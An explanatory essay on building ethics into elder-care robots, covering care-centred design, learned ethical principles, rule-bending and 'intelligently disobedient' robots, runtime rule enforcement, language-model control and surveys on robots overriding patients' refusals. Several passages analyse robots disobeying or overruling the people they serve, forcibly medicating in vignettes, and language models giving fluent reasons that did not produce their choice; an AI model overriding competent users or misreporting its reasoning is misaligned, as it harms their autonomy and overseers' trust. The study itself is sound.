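A developer can specify the angle, speed and force with which a robot should lift a patient from her bed into a wheelchair. But as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) explain in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, this description leaves out that a human carer can also make eye contact with the patient, assess her physical and neurological condition, and earn her trust during the lift. That trust matters later, when she has to be honest about her symptoms or take her medicine. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning carers can use it without being able to explain how.

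Care ethics is a tradition in moral philosophy that focuses on relationships and how people respond to each other's needs. Following Joan Tronto, van Wynsberghe evaluates care by whether the carer is attentive, responsible and competent, and whether the person receiving care can respond. These criteria require different things depending on the practice and the patient, so a general list of them cannot serve as instructions.

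Van Wynsberghe's method for building these values into robots is called care-centred value sensitive design. The design team first describes how people carry out a care practice without a robot, including its values and each person's responsibilities. The team then describes the robot, analyses the practice again with the robot in it, compares the two analyses and makes recommendations.

When Landuyt tried the method with engineers, the engineers found a gap between describing the robot and evaluating it, when they write most of the software. One engineer wanted the robot to meet patients' needs but said their experience was difficult to take into account "because you cannot measure it". He admitted that he didn't think about the values much during technical work.

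Even so, developers can make some unspoken courtesies explicit once they notice them. The robot TIAGo can slide sideways on its wheels, which is efficient, but people found this movement hard to predict because the robot didn't turn first. Landuyt therefore made it turn before moving off, though this was less efficient. Few carers would think to list facing the direction of travel as part of good care, but it is easy enough to program.

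Where developers can't specify the relational part of a task, they may be able to leave that part to a human. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish goal-directed activities, which people do for a separate result (driving to work), from practice-oriented activities, which people do largely for their own sake (chatting with friends over a drink). Most care activities combine the two, but people can sometimes separate them.

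Their example is collecting urine samples from children having chemotherapy. The laboratory tests the urine for toxins from the drugs. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often don't have time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe's proposed robot, the "wee-bot", would travel to the child's room and wait for a nurse to confirm that she is there. It would collect the sample from the toilet and bring it out to her. She would decide whether the robot should take the sample to the laboratory or test it itself, and she would remain responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

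This protects the nurse from the toxins and keeps her in contact with the child, but it saves her little time because she still has to come to the room. A short-staffed hospital might be tempted to drop the requirement that she come, and the child would then lose that contact. A nurse in the bathroom may also notice things nobody asked her to look for, such as blood on a tissue. To divide a task well, developers need to know what the human contributes to each part, which is hard to find out when the skills are tacit.

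### Letting the older person decide

Unlike collecting urine, lifting is hard to divide between a robot and a nurse, because the carer builds trust during the lift itself. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue that people can reasonably disagree about what kind of activity lifting is. Some see it as a way to get from the bed to the chair, and may prefer a machine that lets them do this without another person's help. Others see it as a moment of contact with someone who cares about them, and may refuse the robot even if it is safer.

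Since both descriptions are legitimate, the authors think that further analysis may never settle which is correct. They would therefore leave the decision to the older person. Developers would then need a way to ask her whether a robot or a human should do the lifting, and to change the arrangement if she changes her mind, rather than a rule that decides for her. Leineweber and colleagues make the more general point that people who think good care consists mainly in human interaction are likely to reject social robots, while people who judge care by its results may accept them.

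The older person's view should prevail over her carer's here mainly because the choice concerns her own body and daily life. The argument needs this premise because if both views are equally legitimate, legitimacy alone can't favour hers. The premise is weaker when the choice also affects someone else, such as a carer who injures her back because a resident refuses the machine.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept some limits on following people's wishes. They think nursing home residents can't always have their preferences met, because many people work there under shared rules and procedures. They also use an example from Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in which a competent person asks a lifting robot to drop her off a high balcony. The robot should refuse, as a human helper who respected her autonomy would.

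Choice also depends on money. If a care home buys lifting robots and dismisses half its staff, residents can still ask for a human to lift them, but they may have to wait in bed for an hour. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe therefore want society to create the political and economic conditions that keep human help available to those who prefer it.

### Choosing and detecting a threshold

Words such as "undressed" and "severe" can make a rule look more precise than it is. One woman may feel undressed in a nightdress, while another may not mind the neighbours seeing her in one. Migraine, at 0.441 on the scale used in the Annie survey, counts as severe if the threshold is 0.4 but not if it is 0.5. The robot can ask each woman once what she minds people seeing, but developers still have to choose a threshold for severity.

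"Highly distressed" causes a further problem because the robot has to detect it from a voice and a face, and it will make mistakes. If high distress is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly give false alarms. Let p be the share of requests that come from a highly distressed user, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of all other requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged requests that really involve high distress is:

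ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose undressed users ask the robot to open the curtains 1,000 times, and are highly distressed 20 of those times. Under Townsend and colleagues' finished rule, the robot opens the curtains if it detects high distress and otherwise refuses. The table compares two settings for the distress detector. All the figures are assumptions.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
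|---|---|---|
| Highly distressed requests flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Other requests flagged by mistake | 10% | 1% |
| Highly distressed, and the robot opens the curtains | 18 | 12 |
| Highly distressed, and the robot refuses | 2 | 8 |
| Not highly distressed, but the robot opens the curtains | 98 | about 10 |
| Flagged requests that involve high distress | 16% | 55% |

With the sensitive setting, the detector is right about 90% of the time, both for highly distressed users and for the rest. Yet about five in six of the requests it flags are false alarms, because the great majority of users are not highly distressed. The robot exposes 98 of these users to the street, although the rule required it to keep their curtains closed.

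The cautious setting prevents about 88 of these exposures, but the robot refuses six additional highly distressed users, so roughly 15 exposures are prevented for each extra refusal. A developer who chooses it is in effect treating one such refusal as less bad than 15 exposures. Setting the detector therefore sets an exchange rate between privacy and distress, even if the developer believes that the two have no common scale.

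The best setting may also differ between homes. If users on a dementia ward are highly distressed in 20% of cases, 69% of the sensitive detector's flags are correct, compared with 16% in the first example. A manufacturer that chooses one setting in the factory can't account for this difference.

In this case, the robot can avoid relying on the detector alone. When the detector signals distress, the robot could ask the user, as a human carer would, whether she still wants the curtains open. A false alarm would take a few seconds of her time and perhaps irritate her. But the robot can ask only if there is time and the user can answer. If a man has stopped responding behind the bathroom door, somebody still has to decide beforehand how long he can be silent before the robot should act.

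## Letting the robot weigh the case as it arises

A fixed rule gives the same waiting time to a man who fell three times last year and a man who likes long baths, unless someone has written an exception. Developers could instead give the robot the relevant considerations and a method for weighing them, and let it decide what to do in each case. Researchers have built or proposed several such methods, though most tests have been in simulation or on paper.

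### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, start from Ross's idea of several duties with no fixed ranking. They ask ethicists for verdicts on particular cases rather than a general ranking of the duties, and a program then looks for a principle that fits all the verdicts. Anderson's *MedEthEx* describes an early version, which advises health care workers on one type of dilemma. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma that ethicists can describe as a choice between two actions.

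In the refused tablet example, the robot can notify the doctor or accept the refusal. An ethicist gives each action a score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The scores below are invented and cover only two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy.

| Refused medicine | Notify the doctor (harm, autonomy) | Accept the refusal (harm, autonomy) | Ethicists prefer | Preferred action minus the other |
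|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Accept | −2, 2 |
| Heart drug | 2, −1 | −2, 1 | Notify | 4, −2 |

The program learns from the last column. With the heart drug, notifying the doctor scores 4 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. Swapping the two actions gives a counterexample, (−4, 2), which the finished principle must reject.

At the start, the principle accepts everything, so any action counts as preferable to any other. The program then raises the minimum difference it requires on each duty until the principle rejects every counterexample. If this would exclude a genuine example, the program adds an alternative clause. From these two cases it would learn that one action is preferable to another if either:

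- it does at least 3 points better on preventing harm, or
- it does no more than 3 points worse on preventing harm and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

If the ethicist had scored both medicines the same on harm, the two cases would be identical but have opposite verdicts. GenEth detects such contradictions, and the ethicist has to resolve them by naming another relevant feature or widening the range of scores. The heart drug's score of 2 could have come about this way.

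Now the patient refuses an antibiotic. Notifying the doctor scores 1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2 and 1. The first clause favours notifying because it scores 3 points higher on harm. But the second clause favours accepting because it scores higher on autonomy and only 3 points lower on harm. The principle therefore ranks the two actions equally, and the ethicists have to give another verdict. If they prefer notifying, the second clause will allow a difference of only 2 points on harm.

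A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that fixed weights can't represent every pattern of verdicts. Clauses also make the robot's choice easier to explain, since a developer can trace it to a clause and then to the cases and ethicists behind that clause.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) applies the approach to a robot for older people, in simulation and on a physical machine. The robot uses what it perceives to score its available actions, ranks them by the learned principle and performs the best one. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz give an example in which the robot compares six actions on seven duties and chooses to remind the user.

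To test GenEth, the researchers asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%).

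The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try again to change her mind. Anderson and Anderson think that because this choice is so sensitive, a machine is less likely to have to make it. A robot that reminds people to take medicine has to make a milder version of the choice whenever someone refuses.

The principle's verdict also depends on the scores it receives. Someone has to decide that missing the antibiotic scores −2, and the verdict would change if they had chosen −1. If the harm is only possible, the score has to reflect its probability too. Anderson and Anderson leave this scoring to other parts of the system, so the robot can apply the learned principle correctly and still make the wrong choice because it misjudged the danger.

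### Bending a rule

People who work under rules sometimes break one to help somebody, which organisational researchers call pro-social rule breaking. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) built a simulated robot that can do something similar. They tested it on their bathroom case, in which an older man has told the robot to stay out. His visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

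The robot first lists the actions open to it, such as staying outside, going in or leaving to charge. One part of the software checks each action against three fixed rules, including one that forbids entering a room the man has put off limits. Another part scores each action on the man's autonomy, his well-being and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. For autonomy, obeying him scores 1, disobeying him −0.7 and physically restraining him −1. The well-being score falls the longer he is out of sight, and faster if he has had emergencies before.

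A third part decides whether to break a rule. It looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions, which an experienced care practitioner had checked, and usually gives the closer ones more influence. It also uses the robot's "character", a set of numbers from 1 to 10 that whoever sets up the robot can choose. In the simulation, well-being was set to 9, and autonomy and availability to 3 each. The robot strongly favours breaking a rule only if both the expert opinions and its character support it.

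The researchers compared this robot with one that always obeyed the three rules and with a utilitarian robot that averaged the scores after adjusting the availability score. Each step in the simulation represented 30 seconds.

| Case | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| He never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
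| He comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| The robot's battery is almost flat | Leaves to charge at step 26 | Leaves to charge at step 1 and again at step 36 | Leaves to charge at step 26, then goes to find him at step 47 |
| He has had three emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The rule-bending robot does much better in the second case, where the man never comes out. In the third case it walks in on a man who is merely slow, and Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that the other two robots did better. The robot couldn't have told the two cases apart, because they look the same from outside the door until the man comes out. The fifth case is hard to interpret because the paper lists the man's stay as only 10 minutes, or 20 steps, yet the utilitarian robot goes in after him at step 82.

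The comparison is also rather unfair to the alternatives, because the rule-following robot had no rule about time. Ramanayake and Nallur left its rules incomplete on purpose, since real rules have gaps too. But one exception allowing it to enter after 15 minutes would have made it behave much like the rule-bending robot in the second and third cases.

The utilitarian robot's long wait seems to come from its scores, and a utilitarian who cared about the man on the floor would choose different ones. Going in scores −0.7 for autonomy and 0.7 for well-being, which add up to 0. Staying out scores 1 for autonomy, plus a well-being score that approaches −1 but never reaches it, so the total shrinks toward 0 but stays above it. The robot probably went in only when the difference had become too small for the software to distinguish from zero.

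Rule bending adds a way to handle combinations of circumstances that nobody wrote down. If a man with a history of falls takes an unusually long bath while the robot's battery is nearly flat, the situation may match no written exception but resemble several cases on which an expert has given an opinion. Whether the robot finds the right cases depends on how it measures similarity, and five simulated cases can't show how often it would be wrong.

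### Giving the robot a character

People in different homes may want the same robot to behave differently. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) therefore developed the idea of character further, drawing on virtue ethics, the tradition of judging conduct by the character it expresses more than by rules or results. Installers tune the robot's character to the place where it will work. The researchers simulated a medication dilemma with four character profiles and six cases, and had two ethicists rate the responses. The robot also explains its choices by filling in prepared templates.

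Tuning makes the robot's priorities visible, which is better than hiding them in the code. But a setting of 9 for well-being is far less than what a virtue ethicist means by a virtue. A kind nurse knows when to stop reminding someone, and most of that skill is noticing things about the patient. The character settings only change how the robot responds to what it has already detected.

The scoring also loses some distinctions. In this version, reporting to a carer counts as much against autonomy as disobeying the resident. A resident might not mind a report to the daughter she chose as her contact, but be furious if the robot ignored an order. In the Annie survey, respondents judged texts to other people as a matter of privacy, separately from autonomy.

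Someone also has to be responsible for the settings. If a care home's manager chooses them, she may prefer to set well-being at 9, because families and inspectors are more likely to complain about an injury than about an unwanted visit to the bathroom. Residents could reasonably ask to see the numbers, and to set their own where the result affects only them.

### Refusing with a reason

A trained guide dog disobeys when its handler tells it to step into traffic. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a care robot that would disobey in a similar way and explain why. In its example, Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which is forbidden in the home. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes.

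The robot would go through five steps:

1. Keep track of standing objectives, such as residents' health and safety.
2. Work out what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
3. Work out how he plans to do it. The robot offers chewing gum, he insists on the bag, and the robot concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. Check this plan against the standing objectives. Smoking could harm his lungs, though a refusal could worsen his depression.
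5. Find a way through, for example by refusing, giving the reason, and offering gum, meditation or a conversation with a nurse.

The third step is weak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Mohammed wants cigarettes when he asks for the bag, and that if so, he would insist on the bag 90% of the time. If he wants something else, such as his phone, he would probably insist too, say 80% of the time, because gum is no substitute for a phone. After he insists, the chance that he wants cigarettes is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%, so his insistence gives the robot almost no evidence that he wants them.

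Paster and colleagues mention the phone themselves. They admit that their method assumes Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, though he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. They include no test results, and they leave designers to decide when a robot should disobey.

The home's smoking ban is a better reason to refuse Mohammed's request than the harm to his lungs, because smoke affects other residents and the ban applies to everyone. But he has only asked for a bag, which the ban doesn't forbid. The robot could bring it and remind him of the ban.

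An honest explanation can still help. If the robot says it won't fetch the bag because it thinks there are cigarettes inside, Mohammed can tell it that he wants his phone. He can't correct the mistake if it says only "I'm sorry, I can't do that". But explanations can also reveal too much. Paster and colleagues note that a full answer may disclose another resident's private information, and the robot would also disclose Mohammed's if it mentioned his depression in front of a visitor.

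### Enforcing rules while the robot works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* keeps the written rules but leaves the choice of which one to apply until the robot is about to act. A separate layer of software monitors the robot's surroundings, checks the rules whenever a relevant condition changes, and sends the robot any action they require, which replaces whatever the robot had planned. The staff can change the rules without rebuilding the rest of the robot, even while it is running.

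The researchers wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre:

| Occasion | What the robot normally does | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is ready to train | Greets her in her own language and starts | Closes the door first if she cares about privacy; if the room is too warm, asks to keep it open |
| She agrees to the open door | Greets her and starts | None |
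| She refuses, and the room is too warm | Closes the door and alerts a nurse | None |
| She is not exercising | Shows the next exercise after a minute | Encourages her if she did too few repetitions; if it has already done so, asks on its screen how to proceed; if exercise has caused a physical problem, suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| She complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourages her | Stays quiet if she prefers silence |
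| Someone asks for her data | Shares them | Refuses and explains if she has not consented or the person has no authority to see them |
| She asks for food between meals | Explains why she can't eat now | If her glucose is low, gives her an approved snack and informs a nurse |
| She is not ready for a meal | Reminds her | Wakes her gently if she is asleep; during REM sleep, leaves her and informs a nurse; if her blood sugar may fall too low, alerts a nurse |
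| She is ready for a meal | Delivers it | If she wants something outside her diet, explains and delivers the planned meal; offers an approved alternative if her training allows it or she is very distressed |

In 750 simulated situations with randomly chosen conditions, the layer always selected the action that the rules required. It added 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The delay grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed small for rule sets of realistic size. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a real ARI robot, where they had not yet implemented the time limits.

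These results show that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good, because the researchers took the correct answers from the rules themselves. For example, under the final exception in the first rule as printed, the robot does nothing if it has not asked permission to keep the door open, so it would never ask. The exception should presumably read "if it has already asked", but software with the same error would still have passed every test based on the rule.

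The fourth rule has a less obvious problem. As in Troquard and colleagues' version, each exception applies only if the earlier ones hold, so a physical problem matters only after the patient has done too few repetitions and the robot has encouraged her. If she completes the set and hurts her knee, the robot shows her the next exercise, although a physiotherapist would probably want to hear about the knee first. The researchers chose this order so that the robot would not confuse low motivation with injury, and they expect its other software to handle severe problems.

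Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and improved several of them, but all four were academics who publish on such rules, and no patients or nurses took part. A patient might have objected to the rule about food between meals, since a competent adult with diabetes is entitled to eat a biscuit, and the researchers record that the rule reduces the patient's autonomy and dignity.

### Robots directed by language models

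A language model can take a request in ordinary speech and a description of the room and reply with an action, which makes it attractive for the parts of care that developers struggle to specify. Paster and colleagues suggest using one to infer what Mohammed wants or to word the robot's refusal. Developers could go further and let the model decide whether to refuse, guided by a constitution, a list of plain-language principles that the model receives along with a description of the situation.

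The best-known constitution for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. His first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. His second requires obedience unless that would break the first. Applied literally in a care home, these laws would impose the strict ranking that Townsend and colleagues avoided. The robot could not bring Emma her whisky or Jack his junk food, and it would have to call for help every time Louis fell. Paster and colleagues call the laws impractical and mention a revision by Robin Murphy and David Woods, whose second law requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. This suits care better but doesn't specify what is appropriate for a patient.

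Under a constitution written for Annie's home, the robot might have to respect her decisions unless she is in serious danger, share as little as possible, and ask a human when unsure. These instructions are sensible, but they leave the model to decide what counts as serious danger and how unsure it must be before asking. The hardest part of Townsend and colleagues' procedure is the one where people argue about whether privacy matters more than distress. Developers would have handed that part over to a process that nobody can inspect directly. The model's choice between Annie's wishes and her safety could then depend on details such as whether safety appears first in the constitution, or whether a relative described her as "confused" or "forgetful".

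Another weakness is that a user may be able to change the robot's decision with an unverified claim. Emma could say, for example, that her doctor has changed his mind about the whisky. A program that requires a new entry in her medical record would not act on this, but a language model might. However, being able to act on what a user says helps when Annie reports that the tablets make her sick.

The model can also generate a fluent reason for whatever it does, but that reason may not be what produced the choice. Developers can trace a wrong decision in GenEth to a clause and the cases behind it. If a language model makes a wrong decision, they can reword the constitution and try again, but they can't be sure that the new wording will fix that fault and change nothing else.

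A safer arrangement would combine the two. The developers of the run-time layer say that the robot underneath it may use any method to plan its behaviour, including learning. A language model could therefore interpret Annie's words and propose a response, while the layer blocks any message to someone she has forbidden the robot to contact. The layer would need reliable information to do this. If it relied on the model's own report of whether Annie had consented, it would not catch the model's mistakes about her consent.

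### Rules and judgement compared

Fixed rules are the most predictable. Louis can learn that the robot calls for help after ten minutes and plan around that. It would be harder for him to predict what a robot would do after comparing his fall with three similar cases, even if its decision were better on average. The GenEth robot is in between, because its principle stays the same until someone adds a case, but the scores it applies change with what the robot perceives. A language model is the hardest to predict, because small changes in wording can alter its answer.

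Predictability matters most when people plan around what the robot will do. A man who bathes with the door shut, for example, needs to know when the robot will open it. People don't plan around how the robot words a reminder, so variation there does little harm.

Fit to the person favours judgement in the moment, but less than it first appears. A rule can include Louis's own waiting time and the name of the person he wants called, which covers much of what makes his case different. Judgement helps with differences that nobody anticipated, but it depends on the robot's sensors. A system that weighs ten considerations but can detect only four may fit the person no better than a rule with four exceptions.

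Users and developers need different explanations. Annie wants to know why the robot told her doctor, and "because you refused your heart tablets twice" may be enough. An investigator wants to know why the robot classified the tablets as heart medication, which rule or case it used, and who approved it. Written rules and GenEth's clauses can provide much of this information. The rule-bending robot can too, if it stores the cases it retrieved, its scores and the character settings.

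The investigator can then try to find out who is responsible for the error. If a rule was wrong, the investigator can ask the group that wrote it to defend it. With a learned principle, the fault may lie with the ethicists' verdict, the duty scores or the sensor. With a tuned robot, the developer can blame the care home's settings, and the care home can blame the developer's scoring. A language model involves another company, which may never have considered medicines when it trained the model. Someone is still responsible in each case, but whoever buys the robot should settle in advance who approves each part, because the user will find it very hard to establish this after an accident.

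These differences suggest using fixed rules for limits that people must be able to count on, such as never using force and never sending pictures from the bathroom. The robot can have more discretion over timing, tone and the order in which it tries things. Decisions such as whether to report Annie's refusal fall between the two. They have serious consequences and depend on facts the robot may lack.

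### When to call a human

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. A robot could apply this by referring the decision to a person when its learned principle produces a tie, as in the antibiotic case. The rule-bending robot could do the same when the expert opinions conflict with its character settings. A language model's estimate of its own confidence would be a poor trigger, because GPT-4's confidence scores were unreliable when it helped to check rules.

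Escalation is most useful when a human can find out something the robot can't. A nurse can ask Annie why she refused, notice that she is slurring her words, and assess whether she has capacity. When two well-understood options are tied, however, the nurse may know no more than the robot, so she would have the authority to decide but no better grounds for the decision.

Some decisions should stay with the user. If Annie has the capacity to decide and refuses a painkiller, calling a nurse is itself a decision, because it involves someone else in a choice that was hers and reveals that she refused. A robot that escalates every uncertain case will therefore take more privacy from people with unusual wishes, because their cases look uncertain more often.

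Frequent calls also take up staff time. Suppose 40 residents take medicine twice a day and refuse one dose in twenty, which makes four refusals a day. If each report takes a nurse ten minutes, she spends 40 minutes a day on them. If only one refusal in four involves a medicine that is dangerous to miss, she spends 30 of those minutes on refusals the robot could have accepted. Four of the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot can end with a message to a nurse. This may work in a centre with nurses on duty, but if a man lives alone, the only person the robot can contact may be a daughter an hour away.

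If the man in the bathroom answers when the robot knocks, the robot needs neither its camera nor a carer. If he doesn't answer, the main drawback of calling a carer can be the delay, because the carer's travel time adds to the time the robot has already waited. The robot could look in first, which would spare him a stranger's visit if he is only slow. Some people would rather be seen undressed by a machine than by a carer, while others would mind the camera more, so he should decide in advance which the robot tries first.

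The robot also has to do something while it waits for a reply. It can hold back a tablet until the nurse rings, because it can usually give the tablet later, but it can't delay a fall. Somebody therefore has to write a rule in advance for what the robot should do when nobody answers.

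## Testing and revising the behaviour

Suppose Annie refuses her heart tablet twice and the robot texts her doctor within the hour, as its rule requires. The software has worked, but Annie may be furious, and her anger may be justified. Testers therefore have to ask separately whether the robot follows its rules, whether the people affected accept its actions, and whether those actions are right.

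Whether a robot follows its rules, whether people accept the result and whether the result is right are separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. If a robot is supposed to report every refusal but its battery dies before it can report that Annie refused a painkiller, it has broken its rule. Yet Annie will probably be pleased, and arguably nothing has gone wrong. Engineers can test whether the robot follows its rules, and developers can ask people whether they accept the result. Experiments can also correct mistaken beliefs about the facts, but they cannot establish that the result is right.

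### Whether the robot follows its rules

The enforcement layer for the rehabilitation robot chose the required action in all 750 simulated situations. If it failed in more than about 0.4% of such situations, the researchers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But they set the conditions at random, so they could easily have missed rare combinations. Suppose a fault appears only when ten yes-or-no conditions each have one particular value, and each value is equally likely. The fault would appear in one in 1,024 situations on average, and 750 random tests would have a 48% chance of missing it. Developers should therefore also write tests for the combinations that worry them most.

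The test in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* also left out the robot's perception. The researchers fed the conditions directly to the software so that perception errors would not affect the results. This is a sensible way to test software, but a patient's care also depends on how well the robot perceives. If the robot recognises 95% of refusals, it will mishandle one in twenty even if its software never makes a mistake.

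### A refused tablet, a nurse and a robot

Several experiments test whether people accept the result, using the case of the refused tablet and comparing a robot with a human nurse. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to read a short story set in 2035. Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, looks after a woman at home. The woman has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and she refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the refusal or says she does not accept it and the woman will have to take the medicine. Lena does not use force, and the story ends there.

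Each participant read one of eight versions of the story, chosen at random. Of 841 volunteers, the researchers excluded 223 who had left more than half of the answers blank and 94 who failed an attention check. The remaining 524 people rated Lena on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena overrides it | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
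| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

Partial η² (eta squared) is the variation in the ratings that Lena's decision accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The decision therefore had a large effect on warmth, a medium effect on acceptance, and small effects on competence and trustworthiness.

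The result for trustworthiness also depended on what Lena had said. When she explained the benefits of the medicine, overriding the refusal raised her rating from 5.01 to 5.54. When she explained the harm of not taking it, her decision made no difference to the rating.

The measure of moral acceptance averages 16 items, including ratings of whether Lena is sympathetic and whether she is nice. These two items are close to warmth, so some of the difference in acceptance may mean only that people liked Lena more when she gave way.

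Participants accepted the robot's behaviour about as much as the nurse's. They rated the nurse as slightly warmer than the robot (4.28 vs. 3.98) and held her much more responsible for her decision (4.44 vs. 3.30, partial η² = 0.116).

A company could use these ratings to justify opposite designs. If it wanted customers to find its robot warm, it would have the robot respect refusals. If it wanted them to trust the robot, it might have the robot insist after cheerfully explaining the benefits. The ratings can't show whether the company should aim for warmth or trust.

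### When the nurse uses force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a harsher story. A doctor orders a nurse, either human or robot, to make sure that an unwilling patient takes a medicine, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has information that the medicine is not absolutely necessary, and either disobeys the doctor or gives the medicine by force.

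In four experiments, participants rated the decision on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the robot and the human about equally for respecting the refusal, but rated the robot lower for using force:

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether colleagues considered the nurse competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
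| 267 library visitors | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

The extra penalty for the robot appeared in every experiment, so it doesn't seem to depend on how competent the robot is, how the patient fares or who gives the order. In the last experiment, people approved most when a robot disobeyed an AI doctor.

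Soares and colleagues found no such penalty. Their averages imply that the nurse and the robot who overrode the refusal both scored 4.54 for moral acceptance. The results may differ because their Lena only insisted, while the nurse in the other story used force. But the studies also differ in the doctor's order, the need for the medicine, the countries and the rating scale, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of force. A single experiment could do so by comparing asking again, insisting and using force.

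Some of the ratings are poor guides to what is right. People preferred that a competent human nurse respect the patient's refusal, but they rated an incompetent one 0.35 points higher when she followed the order and used force. A patient's right to refuse can't depend on the nurse's reputation among her colleagues.

Laakasuo and colleagues also found that people rated decisions lower if the patient died the next day, although the story mentioned only a sudden illness and did not connect the death to the nurse's decision. Someone reviewing a real robot's decision after a death could easily make the same mistake.

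Later research extends the comparison to decisions about life support but does not repeat the medication experiments. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues report eight experiments, mostly about unconscious patients, with 5,837 participants. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. The difference persisted when the AI only recommended withdrawal. It disappeared when the doctor continued life support, and when the doctor ended the patient's life at the patient's own request. This fits the medication studies, in which people did not penalise the robot for doing what the patient wanted.

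### Whether norms for nurses apply to robots

These experiments support requiring robots, like nurses, to respect a competent patient's refusal. They give less support for allowing robots the same exceptions as nurses. Developers can't assume that people who would let a nurse use force in an extreme case would let a robot do the same.

Interviews by Laakasuo and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. An anthropologist read 30 residents of nine care homes in Finland, aged 69 to 97, a story about a robot nurse giving a patient medicine by force. Many concentrated so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the anthropologist asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought it would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because they could ask her why, or she could check the order with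 the doctor.

A robot could provide part of what the second group wanted by naming the doctor, showing the order, and connecting the patient to someone who can change it. Providing a person who is answerable for the robot's actions would be harder. Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for them, and many weren't sure who should be responsible, but they were adamant that the robot was not. A norm that lets a nurse use her discretion assumes that someone can later ask her to justify her decision. A robot with the same discretion needs a named human who has agreed to justify its decisions.

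Professionals also set different limits for robots. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, critical care nurses accepted robots only if they were limited, supervised and accountable to nurses, and were especially wary of letting them give medicines. One nurse would not let a robot into a patient's room unless he was there himself. Some caregivers surveyed by Londoño and colleagues likewise wanted caregivers to remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. These limits are easy to respect in an intensive care unit, where a nurse is close by, but if Annie lives alone, they would prevent her robot from doing most of what it is meant to do.

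People sometimes expect a robot to intervene more than a human. Soares and colleagues describe research by Malle and others about a runaway trolley that will kill four people unless someone sacrifices one. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one person, and blamed the robot more for doing nothing. If this carried over to care, people might blame a robot that waits outside the bathroom more than a carer who does the same. But killing one person to save others is very different from responding to a long bath, so developers would have to ask people about the bath scenario specifically.

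### Seven challenge scenarios

Ramanayake and Nallur propose a small set of test cases for elder-care robots, which they developed from the literature and from informal conversations with care workers, older patients and their families. The set includes their cases of the bathroom and the refused tablet. The other five all involve privacy:

| Situation | Values in conflict | What might change the answer |
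|---|---|---|
| A caller steers a camera robot into a lounge where other residents don't want to be seen | The caller's autonomy and the residents' privacy | Everyone agreed beforehand, or the home uses the robot for care rather than family calls |
| A resident takes a video call while visiting someone who is ill in bed and doesn't want to be seen | The autonomy of the caller and the resident, and the sick person's privacy | The caller is the visiting resident's own doctor or regular carer |
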